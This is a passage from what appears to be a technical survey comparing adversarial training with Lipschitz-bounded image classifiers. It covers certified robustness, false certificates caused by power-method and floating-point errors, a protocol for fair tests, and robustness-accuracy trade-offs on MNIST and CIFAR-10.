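On MNIST, the same model performs best throughout, but its measured robustness varies a lot with the attack. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, it kept about 81% accuracy under FGSM and 53% under PGD. At that budget, PGD reduced the accuracy of every model without the penalty to almost zero. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the penalty raised the prototype model's average distance to an adversarial example from 1.57 to 2.93.

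On CIFAR-10, the penalty seemed to help the prototype model under FGSM and PGD, yet the Carlini–Wagner distance was 0.194 both with and without it. This may be because the norms differ, or because one measure is accuracy at a fixed budget and the other is an average distance. The two linear classifiers with the penalty were more robust than the prototype model without it to small FGSM perturbations, but less robust to larger ones. Khan and colleagues write in one place that the penalty clearly helped these linear classifiers on CIFAR-10 at small budgets, and in another that it did not.

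The attacks maximised cross-entropy for the linear models and a different loss for the prototype models, so part of the prototype models' lead may come from a less effective attack. The Carlini–Wagner results also varied between runs. On Imagenette, the average distance for the ordinary linear model rose from 0.36 to 0.46 between two runs, a larger change than the 0.027 that the penalty added to the prototype model's distance.

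In preliminary experiments, Khan and colleagues accidentally included the Lipschitz penalty in the loss that the attack maximised. The attack therefore partly optimised a quantity that does not affect the prediction, so the network looked much more robust than it was. They warn others about this mistake, which is easy to make with any soft penalty.

The penalty did not enforce its limit either. At the end of training, 25% of the sampled pairs on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 still violated it, so L = 0.032 cannot support a certificate. Khan and colleagues used only one random start per attack, did not run AutoAttack and did not adversarially train any network, so their results don't show how the method compares with adversarial training.

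### False certificates

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, obtained a nearly perfect certified score for a network with no defence. They trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of its last layer. These changes cancel, so the network still computes the same function. Leino and colleagues' program for certifying GloRo networks then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 budget of 1.58. But Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of which the program had certified, so the network's true robust accuracy is at most about 13%.

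The cause was a small error in the power method, which estimates a layer's spectral norm by repeatedly replacing a vector v with WᵀWv and rescaling it to length 1. To avoid dividing by zero, the program added 10⁻⁹ to the length before dividing. When the weights are tiny, the length is smaller than 10⁻⁹, so the vector shrinks at every step and the program underestimates the norm. The program also wrongly certified any image at every radius if all its class scores were equal, although such an image lies exactly on a decision boundary.

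The power method can give a false certificate even when it is implemented correctly. Its estimate is ‖Wv‖/‖v‖ for the current vector v, while the spectral norm is the largest value of this ratio over all nonzero vectors. The estimate is therefore never too high, and it is too low until v points in the direction that W stretches most. Suppose a layer has singular values of 2 and 1.9, and v starts halfway between the two corresponding directions. After five steps the estimate is 1.974, about 1.3% too low. The product over ten such layers would be 12% too low, and every certified radius would be about 14% too large. If v starts perpendicular to the direction that W stretches most, the estimate stays at 1.9 however long the method runs.

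Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares every singular value, and repeats this n times. The Frobenius norm of the result is at least as large as its spectral norm, so taking the 2ⁿ-th root gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of W. In the same example, five steps give a bound of 2.001. Their certifier is written in a language that lets a computer check its correctness, and uses exact fractions to avoid rounding. This made it slow, and computing the bounds for a CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours.

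The errors in the original program seem to matter little for networks trained in the normal way. On GloRo-trained networks, certified accuracy under the verified certifier was only 0.01 points lower on MNIST and 0.22 points lower on CIFAR-10, so the published GloRo results are probably close to correct. However, the original program could greatly overstate the robustness of a network built to exploit its errors.

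Rounding can also produce false certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) shows that it can make a computed radius too large, so that adversarial examples exist inside it. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that even the verified certifier can fail, because its proof assumes that the network computes without rounding. For normally trained networks, the false certificates he found had radii of at most about two millionths, and he found none for test images at the usual budgets. He then added a bias of a million or more to each unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted its effect in the output layer, which greatly increased the rounding errors. On CIFAR-10, 370 of the certified test images (7.9%) then had adversarial examples within the certified radius. So rounding hardly affects comparisons between honestly trained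 networks, but it matters if the supplier may be dishonest.

A valid certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, but the prediction can still be wrong, as Brau and colleagues point out. A misclassified image can have a large certified radius, and so can an image that an attacker has already moved into another class by exceeding the budget. Certified accuracy therefore counts only correctly classified images.

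### A protocol for a fair test

A test that avoids these problems would have the following steps:

1. Choose the norm before training. If the Lipschitz bound is in the ℓ2 norm, train the other network on ℓ2 attacks. Test both in the ℓ∞ norm as well, but report those results separately.
2. Test several budgets, including small ones that certificates can cover and larger ones that are standard for adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this could mean 36/255, which *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* and many other Lipschitz papers use, and 0.5, the ℓ2 budget on RobustBench.
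3. Give each method an architecture that suits it, and keep the number of weights and the training computation similar. A single shared architecture can be unfair, as in Anil and colleagues' MNIST test, where the network was too small for PGD training.
4. Use the same training data for both, including any generated images. These alone raised LipNeXt's certified accuracy at 36/255 by six points.
5. Train each method at several strengths and compare networks with equal clean accuracy. For adversarial training, vary the training budget or the TRADES weight. For Lipschitz networks, vary the constant or the offset in the loss.
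6. Allow both methods the same number of tuning runs, choose the settings on held-out images and apply the same rule for early stopping. Repeat the final training with several random seeds, since many of the reported differences are only a point or two.
7. Run the same attacks on every network and count an image as robust only if all of them fail. Include AutoAttack, a long Carlini–Wagner attack, an attack that uses only the predicted class, and an adaptive attack on any unusual component. Add iterations and restarts until accuracy stops falling, then check for the five signs of gradient masking.
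8. Compute Lipschitz bounds from above, using the final weights, and report certified and attacked accuracy at the same budgets. Then attack the certified images within their certified radii. A single success means that the certificate is wrong.

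## Why the two approaches give different robustness profiles

Adversarial training lowers the worst loss that an attack can find within a distance ε of each training image, but its objective does not depend on how the network behaves further away. A global Lipschitz bound limits how quickly the network's scores can change anywhere. Measurements only partly support the resulting expectation that an adversarially trained network stays accurate up to about ε and then fails quickly, while a Lipschitz-bounded network loses accuracy gradually. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network fails just beyond the ε used in training, but adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks also lose accuracy gradually.

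### Two classifiers on a line

Suppose each image is a single number. Half the images belong to class A and lie at 0, the other half belong to class B and lie at 6, and the training budget ε is 1. A classifier predicts A where its score is positive and B where it is negative. One classifier uses the score f(x) = 3 − x. The other uses a score g that is 3 up to x = 1.25, falls linearly to −3 at x = 1.75, and stays at −3 after that.

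| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at the two images | 3 and −3 | 3 and −3 |
| Steepest slope within ε of an image | 1 | 0 |
| Steepest slope within 2ε of an image | 1 | 12 |
| Accuracy at ε | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy at 2ε | 100% | 50% |

With a budget of 2ε, the attacker can move a class A image from 0 to 2, where g is already −3. The two classifiers have the same accuracy on clean images and under attacks of size ε, the training budget, so their accuracy at that budget does not show the difference in robustness.

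Adversarial training at ε = 1 would even favour g, because the worst score within the budget is 3 for g and 2 for f. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−score)) is therefore 0.049 for g and 0.127 for f. A Lipschitz limit of 1 rules out g and allows only a score like f to reach 3 and −3 at the two images.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove a general version of the guarantee that f has. Let R₀ be the average squared error of an L-Lipschitz predictor on its training images, and R_ρ the average squared error after an attacker moves each image by an ℓ2 distance of up to ρ. Then

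R_ρ ≤ (√R₀ + Lρ)²

If the classifier has Lipschitz constant L, an attacker who moves an image by a distance ρ can change each prediction, and so increase each error, by at most Lρ. Squaring and averaging the errors gives a mean squared error of at most R₀ + 2Lρ√R₀ + L²ρ², where R₀ is the mean squared error without an attack, because the average error without an attack is at most √R₀. If R₀ = 0.01 and L = 0.5, the mean squared error is at most 0.1225 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.36 at a distance of 1. One value of L therefore gives a bound at every distance, although the bound covers only training images and weakens as ρ grows. A low adversarial loss at ε does not bound the loss at 2ε unless the slope between those distances is also bounded.

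### Slopes near the training images

In the doctoral thesis *Graphs for deep learning representations*, Rosar Kos Lassance (2020) estimated how steeply the outputs of several CIFAR-10 networks change within an ℓ∞ distance r of a training image. The networks included an ordinary one, a Parseval network, the PGD-trained network from Mądry's group and Qian and Wegman's nonexpansive network. Rosar Kos Lassance drew Gaussian noise 1,000 times for each of 100 training images and recorded the largest change in output relative to the size of the noise.

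The estimate cannot fall as r grows, because a larger ball contains the smaller one. It rose fastest and highest for the ordinary network and levelled off at the lowest values for the PGD-trained and nonexpansive networks. The PGD-trained network's slope was low near the images and rose at around r = 0.3, while the nonexpansive network's slope stayed almost constant. The PGD-trained network's curve resembles g, and the nonexpansive network's resembles f.

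The position of the rise fits the explanation less well, because a distance of 0.3 is almost ten times the training budget of 8/255. Part of the discrepancy comes from the noise. If the largest of 3,072 Gaussian values is 0.3, the typical value is only about 0.08, which is two and a half times the budget.

Random noise also misses the steepest directions. For a linear score on CIFAR-10, the most damaging of 1,000 random perturbations changes the score by only about a sixteenth as much as the worst perturbation of the same Euclidean length. The PGD-trained network could therefore become steep well before 0.3 without this showing up under random noise. The experiment supports the difference in shape but doesn't show where the network becomes vulnerable. A more direct test would train the same network at several budgets and check whether the rise moves with the budget.

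Rosar Kos Lassance believes that the nonexpansive network's curve is flat because the network is almost linear between training images. This explanation is plausible for a network with a strict bound, but the thesis contains no test of it.

In a separate experiment with uniform noise, the Parseval network was less steep than the ordinary one far from the training images, but its slope rose quickly close to them. This is consistent with a loose bound on the slope, which allows sharp changes near the data.

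### Certified local slopes

Estimates from noise can only be too low. Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, compute upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant instead. Their method works through the network layer by layer:

1. Bound how far each unit's input can move when the image stays inside a given ℓ2 ball.
2. Use this range to bound the slope of the unit's activation function. A ReLU whose input stays negative throughout the ball, for example, has slope 0.
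3. Use the narrower slope limits to bound the next layer, and repeat.

In one untrained 30-layer network, the product of the layer norms was about 3 × 10¹⁰, while the gradient at the centre of a ball of inputs had a length of 0.0015. As the ball shrank, the best local bounds approached 0.0015. The layer product can therefore be almost useless for judging how sensitive a network is near a particular input, which is why an adversarially trained network can be smooth around its images despite large layer norms.

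They also compared two MNIST networks with at least 98% clean accuracy, one trained normally and the other with a penalty on the Jacobian. They bounded the local Lipschitz constant at 20 points, for ℓ2 radii from 1/256 to 1/2, and ran PGD on the test images at the same radii. At every radius, the penalised network had smaller average bounds and PGD succeeded on fewer images. For the penalised network, the certified radii from the local bounds were on average 6.14 times as large as those from the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which was 236.

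The results support a link between local slope and robustness, but one pair of networks is too few to establish how general the link is. Neither network was adversarially trained, so the experiment also cannot show how slopes under adversarial training differ from those under a Lipschitz penalty.

### Accuracy at different distances

Chen and colleagues attacked five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 96/255. All five included their thresholding step, which sets small activations to zero. The table uses the lightest setting, which raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by less than one percentage point. AWP perturbs the weights as well as the images during training, and RST-AWP adds extra training images.

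| Network | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 85.57% | 79.72% | 72.81% | 57.30% | 24.21% | 1.21% |
| AWP | 85.80% | 80.34% | 75.08% | 61.53% | 30.50% | 1.89% |
| RST-AWP | 88.82% | 84.47% | 79.03% | 66.03% | 34.02% | 2.01% |

Accuracy falls gradually as the attack budget increases past the usual 8/255. The TRADES network loses 3.9 percentage points per 1/255 between 4/255 and 8/255, and 4.1 points per 1/255 between 8/255 and 16/255. For RST-AWP, the rates are 3.3 and 4.0. Across all five networks, accuracy at 16/255 is 42% to 55% of accuracy at 8/255, so about half of the images classified correctly under attack at 8/255 are also classified correctly at 16/255. These figures come from PGD, which gave accuracies four to six points higher than AutoAttack at 8/255 and may overestimate accuracy by a different amount at larger budgets.

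The decline is probably gradual because images lie at many different distances from the decision boundary. In the one-dimensional example, every image of a class fails at the same distance, but in a real dataset some images fail well inside ε and others have a much larger margin than training required. Smoothness learned around one image may also extend to its surroundings, since the same weights process every image. Both explanations are conjectures, because none of the experiments separates them.

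Comparing FGSM, which takes one step, with PGD, which takes many, gives some evidence about how the loss surface changes beyond the training budget. If the loss is close to linear, FGSM does nearly as much damage as PGD. For RST-AWP, accuracy under FGSM exceeded accuracy under PGD by 1.5 points at 1/255, 9 at 8/255, 23 at 16/255 and 32 at 32/255. The widening gap suggests that the loss surface is more curved farther from the images, as one would expect if training had straightened it mainly within the budget. However, larger perturbations would also encounter more curvature in an ordinary network, so the gap does not prove that training is the cause.

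The accuracy of the MNIST network from Mądry's group drops sharply just beyond the perturbation budget used in training, probably because of the thresholds in the network's first layer. Those thresholds suit black-and-white digits, so the drop is weak evidence that adversarial training produces a similar drop on other datasets.

Lipschitz-bounded networks do show the expected gradual decline. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) compared two small fully connected CIFAR-10 networks, both with about 45% clean accuracy. One was trained with a cap on the singular values of every weight matrix and had a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other was trained with ordinary weight decay and had a bound of 7,618.8. These bounds use a norm that averages over the entries of the input and output. In the Euclidean norm, they are about 0.87 and 435.

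Under ℓ2 attacks on 2,000 test images, the capped network's accuracy fell more slowly than the other network's as the attack budget grew. The average probability it gave the correct class started lower but also fell slowly, while the other network's dropped sharply. The networks used different optimisers as well as different constraints, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference. Newhouse and colleagues did not adversarially train a network for comparison.

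The margin certificate also tends to make certified accuracy fall gradually as the radius grows. With a fixed Lipschitz bound L, certified accuracy at radius r is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a margin of at least about rL√2, so the profile is the distribution of margins over the test set. For the largest LipNeXt network, certified accuracy falls by 11 to 13 points for each additional 36/255 of radius.

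### Noise and other image changes

Rosar Kos Lassance also tested the CIFAR-10 networks on 15 kinds of image corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, each at five strengths. The last column gives the extra error that the corruptions caused.

| Network | Clean error | Error with corruption | Added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.9% | 31.6% | 19.7 points |
| Parseval | 10.2% | 30.5% | 20.3 points |
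| Nonexpansive | 20.9% | 28.5% | 7.6 points |
| PGD-trained | 12.8% | 18.8% | 6.0 points |

The PGD-trained network had the lowest error on corrupted images and lost the least accuracy, although it was not deliberately trained on any of these corruptions. The nonexpansive network lost only slightly more accuracy, but it was much less accurate to begin with. Rosar Kos Lassance suggests that smoothness near the images matters most, because the PGD-trained network has this smoothness without the nonexpansive network's loss of accuracy.

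The thesis calls the comparison "not entirely fair". The PGD-trained network was larger and was also trained with random data augmentation, which alone can reduce errors on corrupted images. The nonexpansive network lacked residual connections. The results therefore do not isolate the effect of adversarial training.

Parseval training gave almost no protection against these corruptions. The Parseval-trained network's error on corrupted images was about one point lower than the ordinary network's, and its error on clean images was lower by slightly more.

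Further experiments in the thesis showed the same weakness under attack. Against 20-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255), a Parseval network kept 1.72% accuracy and an ordinary network kept 1.18%. A PGD-trained network in the same series kept 32.78% at 8/255, about three times that budget, and had 76.39% clean accuracy. Cisse and colleagues had measured 69% for their Parseval network against FGSM at a similar strength. Their network was different, but the contrast suggests that most of the 69% was due to FGSM being a weak attack.

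In the thesis's experiments, the average accuracy of Parseval networks also fell below that of ordinary networks when 40% of the activations were switched off at random during testing. A penalty that keeps weight matrices close to orthogonal does not by itself protect against every disturbance at the input or inside the network.

### How the norm affects the profile

The choice of norm is another reason the profiles differ. By the dual-norm formula, ℓ∞ adversarial training approximately penalises the sum of the gradient's absolute entries, whereas an ℓ2 Lipschitz bound limits the gradient's Euclidean length. These measures differ most in how they treat a score that depends on only a few pixels.

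Suppose one linear score has a weight of 1 on a single pixel value, and another has a weight of 1/3,072 on each of CIFAR-10's 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ attacker with budget ε can change either score by up to ε, so the attack does not make ℓ∞ training favour either one. An ℓ2 attacker with the same numerical budget can change the first score by up to ε and the second by up to about ε/55. An attacker who can set any one value anywhere from 0 to 1 can change the first score by up to 1 and the second by up to 1/3,072.

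This helps explain why changes to a few pixels fooled the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network more easily than an undefended one. It also predicts that training on ℓ2 attacks will raise ℓ2 robustness, which Rony and colleagues confirmed on both datasets. The dependence on the norm therefore has better experimental support than the idea of a sharp drop beyond ε.

### Adversarial training compared with weight decay

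*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) argues that adversarial training improves robustness to the perturbations used in training but tends to worsen other vulnerabilities. It favours weight decay, which penalises large weights. In a linear classifier, weight decay is a crude form of Lipschitz regularisation, because the weights are the gradient of the score with respect to the input.

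Their argument starts from logistic regression. Let the score be w·x + b, and let m be the score multiplied by 1 or −1 so that it is positive when the prediction is correct. An FGSM perturbation lowers m by ε‖w‖₁, so the two methods change the loss in different ways:

- Adversarial training uses log(1 + e^(−(m − ε‖w‖₁))), which shifts every image towards the boundary by the same amount.
- Weight decay makes w smaller, which scales every m down.

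Scaling w does not change the predictions, so weight decay must improve robustness by changing the direction of w. When every m is small, the logistic loss is close to the straight line log 2 − m/2. All images then have equal influence, and the best w points along the difference between the two class averages. Galloway and colleagues found that training with strong weight decay produced weights close to the average 3 minus the average 7.

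Galloway and colleagues tested weight decay on MNIST images of 3 and 7. Goodfellow and colleagues' undefended logistic regression had 1.6% error on clean images and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. A model initialised from the class averages and trained with weight decay had 4% error on clean images and 59% under FGSM. A very strong L1 penalty on the weights lowered the FGSM error to 25%, but Galloway and colleagues warn that low error at one value of ε does not imply robustness in general. These figures show that weight decay helps a linear classifier, but not that it beats adversarial training, because the 99% baseline had no defence.

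For the other vulnerabilities, they cite earlier attacks on the PGD-trained MNIST network. That network did worse than an undefended one when the attacker could add a constant to all pixels, rotate the image by 20° before the attack, or flip five random pixels. Adding a constant and flipping pixels may again involve the thresholds, since both can push background pixels past them. On CIFAR-10, the released Mądry network gave maximum confidence to unrecognisable images that an attack had built from random noise. Such images lie far from all the training data, where the adversarial objective does not constrain the network.

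Galloway and colleagues also report that a small CIFAR-10 network, tuned with both ideas in mind, resisted medium and large changes to a limited number of pixels better than the Mądry network did. The smaller network had about a hundredth as many weights and remained competitive under ℓ∞ attacks.

Their general claim is too broad. Schott and colleagues' tests support it for changes to a few MNIST pixels, but the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had the smallest increase in error under the 15 corruptions tested in the thesis. Adversarial training can worsen a particular vulnerability, especially when the network learns a solution that works only for the norm used in training, but the evidence does not show that it usually does.

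### Whether robustness must cost accuracy

Both defences usually lower clean accuracy, but robustness at a budget ε is incompatible with accuracy only if images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other. Rosar Kos Lassance found that hardly any pairs of CIFAR-10 training images from different classes are within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.3. At the usual budget of 8/255, 2ε is only 0.063.

Huster and colleagues showed that if the classes are well separated, a Lipschitz function can classify the given images accurately and robustly. If two classes are at least 2r apart, one such function takes the distance from the input to the nearest image of the other class, subtracts the distance to the nearest image of its own class, and halves the result. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the size of the move, so the function is 1-Lipschitz. Its value at any given image of the class is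 at least r, so no perturbation smaller than r can make it negative. For classes 0.3 apart, r is 0.15, or about 38/255.

The 0.3 separation between classes is a diameter, so the corresponding radius is 0.15. The thesis compares the separation directly with the PGD-trained network's rise at r = 0.3, which makes the match look closer than it is.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found that several standard image datasets, including MNIST and CIFAR-10, have enough separation between classes for a locally Lipschitz classifier to be both accurate and robust at the usual perturbation budgets. They also measured the accuracy, robustness and local Lipschitz constants of networks trained with several methods. In their view, current methods lose accuracy either because they don't make the network smooth enough near the images or because the smoother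 network generalises poorly to test images. Adding dropout to robust training improved generalisation.

Although such a classifier exists, training may not find it, and it may not classify new photographs well. Farnia and colleagues' adversarially trained networks, for example, were far less accurate on attacked test images than on attacked training images.

A tight global bound can also prevent the network from fitting even its training images. Suppose nine images of class A lie at 0 and one image of class B lies at 0.5, with positive scores indicating class A. If the slope limit is 1, the scores at these two points can differ by at most 0.5. Minimising the logistic loss then gives scores of about 2.3 at 0 and 1.8 at 0.5, so the class B image is misclassified. With a slope limit of 10, the scores are about 3.7 and −1.3, and all ten images are classified correctly. A slope limit of 1 would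 allow a boundary between the images, but only with very small scores for all of them, which gives a higher total loss than misclassifying one image.

Chiron and colleagues found direct support for this explanation by varying only the Lipschitz constant. Clean accuracy rose as they raised the constant, but certified accuracy eventually collapsed. Adversarial training avoids the loss of clean accuracy that a small constant causes, because it allows steep slopes between the balls around the images. It has a similar problem only where the balls of different classes overlap or where the network is too small to separate them.

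Theory also gives little reason to expect an unavoidable trade-off at these budgets. More and colleagues discuss the law of robustness, under which a predictor that fits noisy training labels too closely must have a large Lipschitz constant. For general data, the lower bound on this constant grows in proportion to n^(1/d), where n is the number of training images and d the number of pixel values. For CIFAR-10, 50,000^(1/3,072) is about 1.004, so the growth with n is negligible. The bound could matter more if the images effectively vary in far fewer than 3,072 dimensions.
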